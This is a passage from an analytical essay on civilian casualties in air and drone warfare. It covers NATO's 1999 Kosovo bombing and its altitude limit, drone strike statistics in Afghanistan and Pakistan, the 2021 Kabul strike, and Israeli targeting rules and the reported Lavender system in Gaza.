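That morning an F-16 pilot acting as a forward air controller watched a line of fires move from village to village near Djakovica, a town in south-western Kosovo. He concluded that Serb troops and police were burning people out of their homes. At about 10.30 he saw three dark green vehicles of the same shape beside the newest fire and took them for troop carriers. He bombed the lead vehicle at about 11.10 and left to refuel. The times come from the *Final Report to the Prosecutor* (2000), which a committee wrote for the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY).

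A second F-16 pilot then studied a group of buildings nearby for more than ten minutes. He saw large vehicles in the courtyard, judged that they were probably military, and dropped a 500-pound laser-guided bomb on them at 11.48.

Survivors who had reached Albania described the same attacks to Amnesty International. Serbian police had forced many of them out of their villages the day before, and they were travelling by car and tractor. A bomb hit the first tractor in their column and killed several people. Police officers told the others that NATO was attacking and that they should shelter in a nearby house. Between 100 and 300 people crowded into the house or its yard, where about seven tractors were parked. Ten to thirty minutes later, more bombs fell on and around the house.

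Meanwhile another pilot had found more than a hundred vehicles on the main road south-east of the town. The first twenty looked alike in shape and colour and kept an even speed and spacing, as army vehicles do. An airborne command post, aided by a drone, confirmed that the column was a military target, and the bombing began at 12.19. At about 12.40 the crews learned that staff at the operations centre in Italy had doubts, because Serb forces seldom moved in such long columns. Pilots of slower A-10 ground-attack jets then looked through binoculars and saw military vehicles, but also vehicles of several colours that might be civilian. The order to suspend the attack came at about 13.00. By then the attacks had killed 70 to 75 people and injured about 100.

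It remains uncertain whether any Serb military vehicles were in the column. The survivors Amnesty International interviewed mentioned none, but some witnesses told a journalist months later that the army had moved among the refugees to avoid being bombed. Even if those witnesses are right, most of the people on the road were civilians. The pilots did not knowingly accept civilian deaths in order to hit soldiers, because they thought the column was an army convoy.

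NATO confirmed that the aircraft were at 15,000 feet and that the pilots had judged the target with the naked eye. From the air, the pilots had been sure that the vehicles were military. When they later reviewed the cockpit videos with Brigadier General Daniel Leaf, whose wing had flown the mission, they agreed that the vehicles might be tractors. So the aircraft's cameras had recorded better evidence than the pilots used. Most of the pilots were alone in their aircraft and had to fly, watch for missiles and identify the target at the same time.

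Short recalled that his pilots then asked to fly lower, even though it would increase their risk significantly, because "none of us want to hit a tractor full of refugees again". NATO officials told Amnesty International that crews after that had to check by eye that no civilians were nearby before attacking a target they had found in flight. Short also ordered crews not to attack military vehicles mixed in with civilian ones, though the date of that order is unclear.

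### The train and the village

Two days before the Djakovica attack, an American F-15E fired a guided bomb at a railway bridge in the Grdelica gorge in southern Serbia. A passenger train came onto the bridge while the bomb was in the air and was hit. The crew then aimed a second bomb at the other end of the bridge, but the train had slid forward and was hit again. At least ten people died.

Altitude probably mattered little here. The crew released the first bomb from miles away and steered it by watching a five-inch screen, so flying lower at that distance would not have shown them much more of the track. Amnesty International argues that the aircraft, or another one, could have flown over first to check for trains. That is a fair criticism of the first bomb, but it concerns the crew's preparation more than their altitude. The decision to drop the second bomb is harder to excuse, because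 the crew knew they had already hit a train, but they could have made that decision at any altitude. General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander, explained that the pilot "believed he still had to accomplish his mission".

NATO aircraft bombed Koriša, a village in Kosovo, on the night of 13 May, about a month after commanders had begun to relax the altitude limit. The aircraft dropped ten bombs on what intelligence reports described as a military camp and command post. Displaced Albanians were sleeping there, and estimates of the dead range from 48 to 87. The pilot had seen only the silhouettes of vehicles. A NATO general conceded that at night a pilot could not see people asleep in a house.

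Darkness and old information seem to explain the Koriša attack better than altitude does. NATO said it had known of command posts in the area since late April. Villagers who had fled before the bombing told Amnesty International that Serb forces had been in Koriša in April but had left by the end of the month. NATO also suggested that the Serbs had put the refugees there as human shields, but the evidence for this is mixed.

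Haun made a similar mistake in daylight. On 12 May he saw fresh earthworks of the kind Serb tanks used, with muddy tracks leading from them to a large metal barn near the village of Viti. He received permission to bomb it. When he visited the farm eleven years later, the family confirmed that the tanks had been there but said they had left the day before the attack. The farmer and his wife had since moved their tractor, their car and sixty sheep into the barn. They were in the adjoining house when the first bomb hit, and escaped into the woods. Haun had interpreted the earthworks and tracks correctly, and flying lower would not have let him see inside the barn.

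### Whether flying lower would have saved civilians

The ICTY committee cites a Human Rights Watch investigation of 90 incidents, which estimated that the bombing killed between 488 and 527 civilians. The Yugoslav foreign ministry's detailed list gave about 495 dead and 820 wounded. The committee's own figure was about 500 dead. Yugoslav media claimed thousands, but no documented count supports that.

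NATO flew 10,484 strike sorties, and about one civilian died for every 21 of them. Twelve incidents accounted for 62% to 66% of the deaths, and a single mistake like the one at Djakovica could account for one death in seven.

Lambeth accepts that the altitude floor made it harder to tell military traffic from civilian and contributed to the Djakovica attack, and he repeats this in *Operation Allied Force* (2001), a short summary of his book. But he thinks Djakovica is the only clear case in which altitude was even indirectly to blame for civilian deaths. Most of the other victims died inside buildings that planners had chosen as targets in advance and that crews had no authority to reconsider. Other deaths resulted from faulty weapons or from smoke or cloud that blocked a laser beam.

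He is less convincing about clouds. On 6 April a bomb meant for an army headquarters in Aleksinac hit an apartment building and reportedly killed at least seven people, because cloud had come between the aircraft and its target. A crew flying below the cloud would not have had that problem. He also pays too little attention to the deaths on roads and railways. Besides Djakovica and the train, NATO bombs hit a bus on a bridge at Lužane, killing 39 people, and another at Peć, killing 17. These four incidents killed about 140 people, a little over a quarter of the total. A closer view of the targets might have prevented some of these deaths, but probably not all of them. Even if all of them are attributed to the altitude limit, most of the civilians who died would have died whatever the limit was.

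Short's pilots asked for 5,000 feet to identify a target and 8,000 to bomb it. To judge whether a lower pilot would have seen better, Lambeth instead imagines a jet at 100 feet, which nobody had proposed. He is right that at 500 knots or more it would pass a 250-metre column in under a second, too fast for the pilot to aim precisely. He is also right that laser-guided bombs work best from between 15,000 and 20,000 feet, where they have time to find the target and steady their glide.

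Haun's experience is better evidence. He flew above 10,000 feet, and he says Serb guns kept him there, whatever the rules allowed. When he went lower, he had to swerve constantly to avoid fire, which left him little time to look at the ground. As the war went on, he chose to circle higher and higher because he could search more carefully when he was safer. This supports Strawser and Arkin's argument that safety gives an attacker time to look.

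Haun could also tell refugees from soldiers at that height. On 8 April, six days before the Djakovica attack, a radar aircraft reported a convoy of fifty vehicles west of Pristina, and Haun identified it as a column of refugees. But he flew the A-10, a slow aircraft whose pilots had trained to attack ground forces and carried binoculars that magnified twenty times. A-10 pilots also finally recognised the civilian vehicles near Djakovica. Sending them to look before the bombing might have prevented the attack on the long column without changing the altitude limit. Haun thinks the A-10 was the aircraft most likely to identify ground targets correctly, but that even its pilots had clear limits.

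Drones could go lower still. Haun once watched an unarmed Predator fly straight and level through heavy anti-aircraft fire and thought, "There goes the bravest pilot I've ever seen." The pilot was not on board, and NATO could accept the loss of a drone much more easily than the loss of a crew. It lost 25 uncrewed aircraft during the war. Commanders had few Predators, though, and often diverted them to other tasks. Drones also did not guarantee correct identification, since one was over Djakovica when the command post approved the target.

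Luban's one-to-one limit gives a rough sense of how dangerous low flying would have had to be to justify the altitude floor. If flying lower from the start would certainly have prevented the 70 deaths at Djakovica, NATO could keep its crews high only if doing so saved at least 70 of them. NATO lost two aircraft in the whole war. Even if every aircraft lost had meant a death, low flying would have had to raise losses from two aircraft to 72.

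If lower flying had only a one-in-ten chance of preventing the attack, the expected saving falls to seven lives, and losses would have had to rise from two to nine to offset that. Such a rise is much more plausible against guns that could reach 13,000 feet. Still, only crews searching for vehicles needed to go lower, so only some sorties would have become more dangerous. After mid-April some crews did go lower, and NATO still lost nobody in combat.

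Civilians continued to die after NATO lowered the altitude floor. In the ICTY committee's list of key incidents, about 90 people died up to and including 14 April, and roughly 200 to 240 died afterwards. But NATO also increased its aircraft from 400 at the start of the war to 1,045 by early June and added many new targets, so these figures cannot show whether the lower floor prevented other deaths.

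Lambeth's strongest objection is political. He thinks losing more aircraft might have made the whole operation fail. Planners saw NATO's unity as its greatest weakness and wanted to avoid anything that might damage it, including losing aircrew. If a few dead pilots had ended the campaign, the Kosovo Albanians would have been left to the Serb forces. This is a better argument than one based on the soldiers' own safety, because it takes the lives of the Kosovo Albanians into account. But it depends on a guess about how nineteen governments would have reacted, and a government that wants to avoid losses has an incentive to guess pessimistically.

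The decision to send no ground troops, which President Clinton announced on the first day, may have transferred more risk to civilians than the altitude limit did. Lambeth and Haun agree that it freed Serb units to disperse. Fear of an invasion would have forced them to mass their tanks to block the roads, where pilots could have found them. Instead they hid their armour and drove from village to village in small groups, often in civilian cars, which made them harder to tell from refugees and left them free to go on expelling people. General Michael Ryan, the US Air Force's chief of staff, admitted that air power could not directly stop "door-to-door" violence.

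An invasion would not necessarily have saved lives. Lambeth points out that it would have taken months to prepare, while the expulsions continued. Soldiers would then have had to fight through towns where people were still living. A believable threat of invasion might have helped earlier and with less harm, but Clinton had given that up.

### How the tribunal's committee judged the limit

In May 1999, during the bombing, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) set up a committee to advise on whether to investigate NATO. Some of the complaints she had received accused NATO of fighting a "zero casualty" war at civilians' expense. The committee found "nothing inherently unlawful" about flying above the reach of enemy air defences, but said commanders still had to take practicable steps to distinguish military targets from civilians. Although it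 accepted that crews at 15,000 feet might have been unable to verify a target with the naked eye, it concluded that modern technology had allowed NATO to meet the obligation "in the vast majority of cases".

The committee considered the duty to verify targets high but not absolute. It reasoned that if precautions work in a very high percentage of cases, a few failures do not necessarily mean they are inadequate. This is a sensible general rule, but it fits the altitude limit badly. A crew bombing a barracks at known coordinates hardly needs to see it, so thousands of successful attacks on fixed targets reveal little about whether precautions were adequate when crews attacked traffic from the same height. The relevant success rate is the one for moving vehicles, which the committee did not calculate.

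The committee said that the crews at Djakovica could have benefited from viewing the target from a lower altitude early on. But the tribunal could convict someone of an unlawful attack only if they had acted intentionally or recklessly, and the committee thought that neither the crews nor their commanders had been reckless enough. It said that the attack stopped as soon as anyone suspected that civilians were present, but in its own timeline about twenty minutes passed between the first recorded doubt and the order to suspend. The members disagreed about whether the second bomb at Grdelica showed recklessness, but agreed that the prosecutor should not investigate that attack either.

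The committee advised against investigating any part of the campaign, reasoning that in every case either the law was not clear enough or an investigation was unlikely to produce enough evidence for serious charges. The prosecutor, Carla Del Ponte, accepted the advice in June 2000.

NATO's defenders sometimes read too much into that decision. The committee worked almost entirely from public documents, spoke to nobody who had directed or flown the attacks, and tended to assume that NATO's press statements were honest. NATO gave only general answers to specific questions from the prosecutor's office. The committee's judgment that a prosecution would probably fail also does not establish that NATO took every feasible precaution.

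Amnesty International, which took no position on whether NATO should have gone to war, argued that NATO had not taken the necessary precautions to protect civilians. NATO officials had told Amnesty International's delegates that a crew at 15,000 feet could confirm that an object was the planners' chosen target but could not tell whether civilians had moved close to it. Amnesty International concluded that the altitude limit made it practically impossible to obey the rule that attackers must call off an attack when circumstances change. It also argued that the precautions NATO adopted after the Djakovica attack were basic and should have been in force from the first day. Its initial response (2000) to the committee that reviewed the bombing for the tribunal's prosecutor respected the prosecutor's discretion but complained that the committee had not explained why evidence would be so hard to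 obtain.

Concern for crews also led NATO to adopt a general policy of not warning civilians of attacks. When it bombed Serbian state television in Belgrade on 23 April, killing 16 people, officials said that a specific warning would have endangered the pilots. Amnesty International asked why NATO had not given warnings before cruise missile attacks either, since a cruise missile has no pilot. Surprise can have uses other than protecting crews.

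A.P.V. Rogers, a former head of the British army's legal services, had proposed a way to decide such cases in an article that Amnesty International quotes. He argued that commanders may accept more risk to a crew if the target is important enough. Otherwise, a crew that cannot safely get close enough to identify the target need not go closer, but it should not attack unless it or friendly forces are in immediate danger. On this view, the mistake at Djakovica was to bomb a column that nobody had properly identified, and flying high was permissible as long as crews held their fire when they were unsure. Lambeth reports that crews abandoned many attacks because they were unsure of the target.

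The convoy is still a difficult case for Rogers's rule because the pilots believed the people in it were burning villages. Holding fire might have left other families in danger, but the rule mentions only the attackers and friendly forces.

### The moral criticism and the reply

Several critics thought that the way NATO fought undermined its reason for fighting. Walzer wrote in 1999 that NATO's leaders could not launch a campaign that was sure to kill Serb soldiers and others unless they were prepared to risk their own soldiers' lives, though he agreed that they should keep those risks as low as they could. The political theorist Jean Bethke Elshtain complained that protecting combatants had taken priority over protecting noncombatants. Michael Ignatieff, the Canadian writer, saw a contradiction in fighting a war for human rights while valuing the rescuers' lives above those of the people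 they had come to save. His point is stronger because, as McMahan stresses, many of the civilians whom NATO endangered were the Albanians it was defending.

Military officers made this criticism too. R.A. Mason, a retired senior Royal Air Force officer, thought the campaign gave the impression that some civilian deaths were acceptable in a humanitarian war but losing professional aircrew was not.

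Defenders reply that the realistic alternative was to do nothing. Lambeth reports that NATO ruled out ground troops because its leaders feared heavy casualties and doubted that Congress and the allies would support an invasion. Luban also thinks Clinton would not have sent an army. Critics who insist that soldiers share the risk with civilians may therefore be asking for a war that no government would have fought.

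In the short run, doing nothing might have been no worse than bombing, since Serb forces stepped up the expulsions once the bombing began, and hundreds of thousands of people fled. But the bombing ended with Serb forces leaving Kosovo and refugees able to go home, which inaction would probably not have achieved.

The reply is a reasonable defence of fighting from the air but a poor defence of the 15,000-foot floor, because NATO's governments never had to choose between that floor and staying out of the war. Three weeks into the campaign, Short's crews asked for and got permission to fly lower, and the alliance kept bombing for another eight weeks.

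## What happened to civilians under air and drone strikes since 2001

The crews who bombed the refugees near Djakovica were high up, moving fast and busy flying. Drone crews have fewer of these problems. They can keep a drone circling a house all day while analysts on another continent study the pictures, and American officials came to describe drone strikes as "surgical". But drone crews are also further from the people below than any pilot in a cockpit, and critics expect that distance to make them careless.

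Whether drones seem more dangerous to civilians depends on what they are compared with. A drone might harm civilians more often than a fighter jet but less often than an infantry assault, and the same drone might be far deadlier under one set of orders than under another. People on both sides of the argument often use evidence about one of these comparisons to draw conclusions about another.

### Drones and crewed aircraft

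The best-known evidence against drones comes from Larry Lewis, an analyst at CNA, an American non-profit research organisation. Lewis had access to classified military records, and using data from Afghanistan in 2010 and 2011, he found that a drone strike was about ten times as likely to harm civilians as a strike by a crewed aircraft. *US drone strikes more deadly to Afghan civilians than manned aircraft* (Ackerman, 2013), published in the Guardian, reported that drones had caused ten times more civilian casualties, which is easy to mistake for a total rather than a rate per strike.

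Lewis later explained his terms to the geographer Derek Gregory, who published the explanation in *Playing a blinder*, a post on his blog Geographical Imaginations. An engagement is a use of force against a target, and an incident is an engagement that harms civilians. Drone engagements were ten times as likely to harm civilians as those by crewed aircraft, but the average incident harmed about the same number of people for both. Crewed aircraft also attacked much more often, so they could harm more civilians in total. In a hypothetical example, crewed aircraft make 1,000 strikes and 1% of them harm civilians, while drones make 50 strikes and 10% of them do. If each incident harms four people, the crewed aircraft harm 40 civilians and the drones harm 20.

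Lewis and Vavrichek (2016), in *Rethinking the Drone War*, argue that the difference comes from the whole process around a strike, including how forces train, plan, check the results and learn from mistakes, rather than from distance. The most common mistake in Afghanistan was to take civilians for fighters. According to Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis' *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), which Lewis wrote for the American Joint Staff, this did more harm than blasts that hit bystanders near a real target. Troops mistook men digging drainage ditches for men burying bombs, and farm tools for rifles. A better camera gives a clearer picture of a man digging, but not of his reason for doing so.

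The finding refutes the claim that drones are inherently precise. It is much weaker evidence that removing the pilot causes harm, because commanders did not assign aircraft to targets at random. If they sent drones more often after single suspects in villages, and jets more often against fighters in open country, drones would have the worse record even with equally careful crews. The full study is classified, so outsiders can't judge how similar the strikes Lewis compared were. He told Gregory that he would not expect the same figure in another place or period.

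The categories of crewed and drone strikes also overlap. Helicopters fired the missiles in the 2010 Uruzgan attack, so it counts as a crewed strike, but the error began with the Predator crew in Nevada.

A later analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations put the gap at about thirty to one, comparing drone strikes in places such as Pakistan and Yemen with crewed air strikes in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan. This comparison is weaker than Lewis's, which stayed within one war, because the strikes differed in much more than whether the aircraft had a crew. For example, a jet might bomb an Islamic State trench, while a drone might bomb a car outside a house.

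### McChrystal's order

The war in Afghanistan was also a test of what happens when an army changes its rules while still using aircraft. International forces killed 828 Afghan civilians in 2008. In May 2009, American air strikes killed dozens more in the village of Granai in Farah province. The next month, General Stanley McChrystal took command of ISAF, the NATO-led force.

McChrystal's tactical directive of 2 July 2009 restricted air strikes and artillery fire on residential compounds to a few prescribed conditions, which remain secret. In the released portions, reproduced in the ICRC's *Tactical Directive on the Employment of Force*, he admitted that the "disciplined employment of force entails risks to our troops" but argued that driving the population to the Taliban would create far greater risks. Commanders could still call in fire to defend their soldiers when no other option would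 work. Under the directive, the platoon in the apartment block case could no longer flatten the building if it could safely withdraw.

Civilian deaths fell quickly after the directive. Coalition forces killed 19 civilians from the beginning of July to late August 2009, down from 151 in roughly the same weeks of 2008, according to NATO figures reported in the Los Angeles Times (2009). Felter and Shapiro (2017), in *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy*, report that civilian casualties caused by American, NATO and Afghan government forces fell by 28% in the year after the directive, and civilian deaths from air attacks by more than a third. To account for changes in the amount of fighting, they also calculate civilian casualties per combat incident, which fell from about 0.04 to 0.02 for ISAF.

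The directive may not account for all of the fall. Felter and Shapiro date it from late May, before McChrystal had taken command and some weeks before he signed the directive. The outcry over Granai had probably already made officers more cautious. The directive also did not make Afghans safer overall. Insurgents caused about 0.15 civilian casualties per incident throughout the period, and Felter and Shapiro think restrictions on firepower protected the Taliban too, which probably contributed to a rise in total civilian deaths.

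Many soldiers thought the policy put them in more danger. Felter and Shapiro describe a Ranger platoon that came under fire from a two-storey compound. One man was badly wounded, and the platoon's own weapons could not get through the walls. Its commanders refused a request for a helicopter missile and told the platoon to withdraw. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Risk, Military Ethics and Irregular Warfare* describes a patrol under fire that asked for smoke shells to hide its retreat. The artillery aimed them a kilometre away for fear of hurting civilians, so the smoke did not hide the patrol.

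These cases don't show whether more soldiers died overall. Record numbers died in the summer of 2009, but military spokesmen blamed the arrival of more troops and their push into Taliban strongholds. Kolenda (2016), a former adviser to three ISAF commanders, found in *Civilian Lives and the Fate of Campaigns* that deaths in ground fighting per deployed American soldier fell by 22% between 2010 and 2012, while civilian deaths caused by international forces fell by 41%. Both comparisons start a year after the directive, so they miss its first effects. They also follow a change by McChrystal's successor, General David Petraeus, who found that some officers had added their own restrictions and stopped them from doing so. Kolenda's comparison of 2006 with 2012 spans the directive and shows a 7% fall in the soldiers' death rate, but the rate rose sharply between those years.

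Lewis's study for the Joint Staff likewise found no apparent increase in friendly casualties. That is reassuring about the force as a whole, but some platoons could still have suffered heavy casualties, since a patrol denied support on one day would hardly change a national average.

Restraint may also have protected soldiers by provoking fewer attacks. An ISAF study in 2010 found that attacks on coalition forces rose after ISAF killed civilians and stayed higher for fourteen weeks. In Luban's ratio, S is the risk that a tactic spares soldiers on the day. If an air strike saves one platoon but leads to ambushes on others over the next three months, counting those ambushes would make S smaller, and possibly negative. But the platoon that goes without the strike still faces the immediate danger, and other soldiers get most of the later benefit.

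Shortland, Sari and Nader (2019), in *Recounting the dead*, found from ISAF's records that close air support killed more civilians in Afghanistan than any other tactic between 2010 and 2013. They argue that relying on aircraft reduced the danger to soldiers much more than the danger to civilians. This is the closest comparison between air strikes and ground fighting in the Afghan data, but ground troops often called in aircraft when a fight was already going badly, and some of those fights would have killed civilians even without air strikes.

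Armies can evidently become more careful to protect civilians when they have a reason to. *From Principle to Practice*, a case study of American strategy in Afghanistan, concludes that the military made a serious effort to reduce civilian deaths from air strikes only when its doctrine required popular support. Years of pressure from humanitarian organisations had little immediate observable effect. General McChrystal called civilian protection a legal and moral issue but, above all, "an overarching operational issue".

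### Eight hours over Kabul

On 29 August 2021, as American forces were leaving Afghanistan, a drone destroyed a white Toyota in the courtyard of a family home in Kabul. The missile killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and many Afghans at the airport, and analysts were looking for a white Toyota they believed would carry the next bomb.

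US analysts watched Ahmadi for about eight hours before the Kabul drone strike that killed 10 civilians. He drove colleagues around the city and loaded containers of water, which the analysts mistook for explosives. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, found no breach of the law of war and blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns" (Axios, *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike*, 2021). The review found evidence that children were at the site two minutes before launch (Kaufman and Liebermann, *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians*). Said called the analysts' conclusion "not unreasonable" given the information they had (Dawn, *US watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike that killed 10*).

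Strawser and Arkin expect safety to give an attacker time, and the crew had plenty. But time helps only if the people watching notice evidence against their theory. An aid worker and a bomber might both stop at an office and load heavy containers, so seeing a man do these things should barely change the odds that he is a bomber. The analysts seem to have counted each errand as evidence against the man they were watching, so watching him longer would have made them more suspicious.

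The strike was force protection even though the crew was in no danger, because soldiers and Afghans at the airport were at risk. If the car had held a bomb, holding fire might have led to their deaths, so the case for waiting was weaker than it would be for a robot with no people to protect.

Said warned against drawing wider lessons from what he called a "very unique" strike. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* doubts this and raises questions about the methods used across the programme. The Uruzgan strike supports that doubt, because the surveillance team there made a very similar mistake eleven years earlier. But two cases cannot show how often long surveillance fails, since nobody investigates the cars that crews watched and left alone.

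The New York Times, not the military, established who Ahmadi was. The Pentagon had defended the strike for nearly three weeks before calling it a tragic mistake. JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023) describes 66 redacted pages from a separate Central Command inquiry, which the newspaper obtained through a lawsuit. The newspaper found in them that analysts had reported possible civilian deaths within minutes of the strike. In 2022 the Pentagon responded with a plan to reduce civilian harm in all its operations.

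### Counting the dead in Pakistan

Reporters could visit the house in Kabul, but few could visit strike sites in Pakistan's tribal areas, where estimates of civilian deaths vary widely. Lewis compared the main estimates for 2004 to 2013.

| Source | Civilian deaths | How it counts |
|---|---|---|
| New America Foundation, an American think tank | At least 258, or 456 if the 198 people of unknown status were civilians | Reports from news agencies, newspapers and broadcasters it considers reliable |
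| Bureau of Investigative Journalism, based in London | 416 to 951 | News reports, leaked documents, court papers and its own field investigations |
| Pakistani government, as reported to the United Nations | 400 to 600 | 400 deaths it had confirmed and 200 people it thought probably civilians |
| American officials | None in some periods; usually fewer than ten a year | Public remarks, without a published count for Pakistan |

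Lewis thinks 400 to 600 is a reasonable range, although Pakistani officials believed their own figures were too low. The agreement between the Bureau and the adjusted New America figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because both rely heavily on the same news reports. Good Authority, a political science site, notes that those reports sometimes differ on where a strike took place and whom it killed.

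Much of the difference comes from how unidentified people are counted. Lewis counts them as civilians because the law of war requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian if there is doubt. Just Security's *New study may explode some myths about drones* objects that this rule is meant for deciding whether to fire and is a poor way to compile statistics, since it is very unlikely that every unidentified person was a civilian. The objection seems right. If half of the 198 unidentified people in New America's count were civilians, its minimum for civilian deaths would be about 357.

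A larger problem with the official figures is that they can count dead civilians as fighters. In June 2011 President Obama's adviser John Brennan said that there had not been "a single collateral death" for almost a year. For 2010 alone, according to Lawfare, the Bureau counted between 84 and 193 civilian deaths. An air strike in Afghanistan in July 2008 suggests how an official could honestly make such a mistake. American aircraft hit a group walking to a wedding in Deh Bala district, and a spokesman denied that any civilians had died. The aircrews had taken the group for fighters, so the military recorded the dead as fighters until local people found and identified the bodies.

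The clearest harm of distance may be that it makes civilian deaths harder to discover. An attacker who mistakes civilians for fighters from the air will probably repeat the mistake when he looks at the bodies from the air. In Afghanistan, American ground troops often inspected the site of a strike, and they were far less likely to miss civilian deaths than those who reviewed strikes from the air. Without such checks, an army does not learn which of its methods kill civilians, and it can sincerely report that hardly any do.

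In 2016 the White House published totals for strikes outside the main war zones. The upper figure was 116 civilians killed in Pakistan, Yemen and Africa since 2009, according to PKSOI's *Drone Case Study* (2020), from the US Army War College. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism estimated 380 to 801 for the same period, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

The independent counts disagree about totals but show the same trend. Before 2008, about two thirds of the strikes in Pakistan killed at least one civilian. In 2008 and 2009 about a third did, and from 2010 about one in seven did. In 2013 civilian deaths were close to zero. The operators were equally safe and far away throughout, so distance cannot explain the improvement.

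Part of the fall in the civilian share of deaths may reflect how deaths were recorded. The share dropped in 2008, just as the United States began signature strikes, and reporters who relied on officials may have recorded some of the unidentified dead as militants.

Stricter rules explain some of the later improvement. Obama announced in 2013 that no strike would go ahead without "near-certainty" that it would not kill or injure civilians. *Double Standards* (2021) estimates the effect with a regression discontinuity design, which looks for a sudden break in a trend when a policy begins. The break came about two years before the announcement, and senior officials confirmed in interviews that they had applied the standard by then. The study estimates that the standard prevented 12 civilian deaths a month, or about two per strike.

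The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. Lewis's cautious counts give only about 1.1 civilian deaths per strike for the whole campaign, so a fall of two per strike must come from a different way of counting. Relations between the United States and Pakistan also worsened sharply in 2011, and a study that looks for a break at one date has trouble separating causes that occur at the same time. Still, the study compares drones with drones in the same country, so it is better evidence of the effect of rules than Lewis's comparison of aircraft.

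Defenders of the drone campaign in Pakistan usually compare it with ground fighting. The political scientist Avery Plaw, whose figures the New York Times reported in 2012, collected four estimates of the civilian share of deaths from the strikes, ranging from 4% to 20%. When the Pakistani army fought militants on the ground in the same region, civilians made up 46% of the dead.

This counts in the drones' favour, and modest counting errors could not close the gap. But Pakistan's army was trying to retake towns and valleys, which drones cannot do, and it fought with artillery and aircraft as well as infantry. Its record is therefore weak evidence of what careful soldiers would have done at a single house. A share also leaves out the total number of deaths and how many people lost their homes. The United States would probably not have sent anyone after most of the drones' targets.

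### Gaza since October 2023

Israeli pilots over Gaza were about as safe in 2023 as in the 2008–09 war, because Hamas had almost no means of shooting them down. But after Hamas's attack on 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people, Israeli commanders were willing to accept more civilian deaths.

The New York Times reported in December 2024, after interviewing more than a hundred soldiers and officials, that Israel had loosened its rules on endangering civilians in strikes. In earlier wars, officers could usually approve a strike only if they expected it to hurt no civilians, though they sometimes accepted up to five and rarely ten or more. An order on the afternoon of 7 October 2023 allowed mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilians in each strike, even when the target was an ordinary fighter. In a few cases, senior commanders approved strikes that they knew would endanger more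 than 100. The military tightened some of the rules that November. It acknowledged to the newspaper that the rules had changed after the 7 October attack but said its forces had always fought within the law.

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published interviews in +972 Magazine and Local Call with six intelligence officers about how the Israeli army found its targets. The officers described Lavender, a decision-support system that rated people in Gaza by how closely they resembled known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. In the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 men as suspected militants. The army approved its use after officers checked a sample of several hundred names and found that the system was right about 90% of the time. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to make sure that the target was a man.

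The officers said the army then often bombed these men at home, at night, because they were easier to find there. It accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill a junior fighter.

The Israeli military denied using artificial intelligence to identify terrorists or predict who is one. It called such systems "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process" and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. It said analysts had to verify every target independently, and that it did not carry out strikes when it expected excessive harm to civilians. In both the military's account and the officers', a person approved each target, but the accounts differ over whether that person did any real checking. The officers were anonymous, but a much larger group gave the New York Times matching figures for permitted deaths.

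If the 10% error rate held for all 37,000 names, the system wrongly marked about 3,700 people. That rate covers only whether the marked man was a militant, not who else was in the house. Suppose the army bombs 100 marked men at home and each strike kills five other people. Ten of the men would be wrongly marked, and 500 relatives and neighbours would also die. A perfect version of Lavender would prevent the deaths of the ten men and, if the army then had fewer targets, of the 50 people killed beside them. The other 450 would still die because of the limit that commanders had set.

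Protecting soldiers is a weak justification for that limit. A man asleep at home poses no immediate threat, so bombing him protects soldiers only from what he would do later. Under Luban's one-to-one limit, an attack that kills 15 civilians would have to be expected to save at least 15 lives, which is implausible for most attacks on junior fighters. Kasher and Yadlin's ranking does not clearly permit such an attack either, since they require proportionality regardless of the ranking.

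Estimates of the civilian share of deaths are consistent with the reported rules. The Israeli sociologist Yagil Levy calculated in Haaretz in December 2023 that civilians made up 61% of those killed by air strikes in the first three weeks of the war, compared with about 40% in Israeli air campaigns in Gaza between 2012 and 2022. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on a classified Israeli database that listed about 8,900 fighters as dead or probably dead as of May 2025. Gaza's health authorities had counted about 53,000 deaths by then, which would mean that about 83% of the dead were civilians. The military said the figures were wrong, and Israeli officials had publicly claimed that about 20,000 fighters were dead.

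The 83% is probably too high, because some fighters will have died without appearing on a list of names. It also combines deaths from ground fighting and bombing, and nobody has separated the two well enough to say which was worse for civilians. Comparisons with earlier wars are limited too, because Israel was now trying to destroy Hamas throughout a crowded territory that almost nobody could leave, while Hamas fought from tunnels beneath homes. The civilian share would probably have risen under any rules. But the officers' accounts concern how many civilian deaths commanders permitted in advance for each strike, and neither tunnels nor crowding can explain an increase in that number.

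### How states rank lives

Levy had studied these choices long before the war. *Whose Life Is Worth More?* (2019) describes a "death hierarchy", the order in which a state is willing in practice to risk the lives of its soldiers, its own civilians and enemy civilians. Kasher and Yadlin proposed such a ranking as an ethical rule, while Levy tries to explain why actual rankings differ between wars. His cases include Kosovo, Iraq, Afghanistan, the drone campaign in Pakistan and Israel's wars in Gaza.

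His explanation is based on whether the public sees it as legitimate for its soldiers to die for a cause and for its army to use heavy force against the other side. If the public tolerates heavy force but few deaths among its own soldiers, leaders tend to shift the risk to foreign civilians. If heavy force becomes a liability, as it did in Afghanistan once commanders feared losing the population's support, an army may ask its soldiers to take more risk.

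The war in Gaza since 2023 is hard to reconcile with the view that fear of losing soldiers is the main cause of civilian deaths. More than 400 Israeli soldiers died in the ground offensive that began in October 2023, compared with ten in 2008–09. The Israeli public continued to accept losses that would once have seemed intolerable, but civilians did not become safer as a result. Levy's scheme can accommodate this, because the attack of 7 October made Israelis more willing both to lose soldiers and to use force. That allows a government to put both its own troops and the enemy's civilians in greater danger.

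The approach's weakness is that it has to infer a state's priorities largely from its conduct and casualties. Two armies that valued civilians equally could have very different records if one had better intelligence or fought in less populated areas. Written limits on expected civilian deaths are more direct evidence of how commanders rank lives, but armies seldom publish them.

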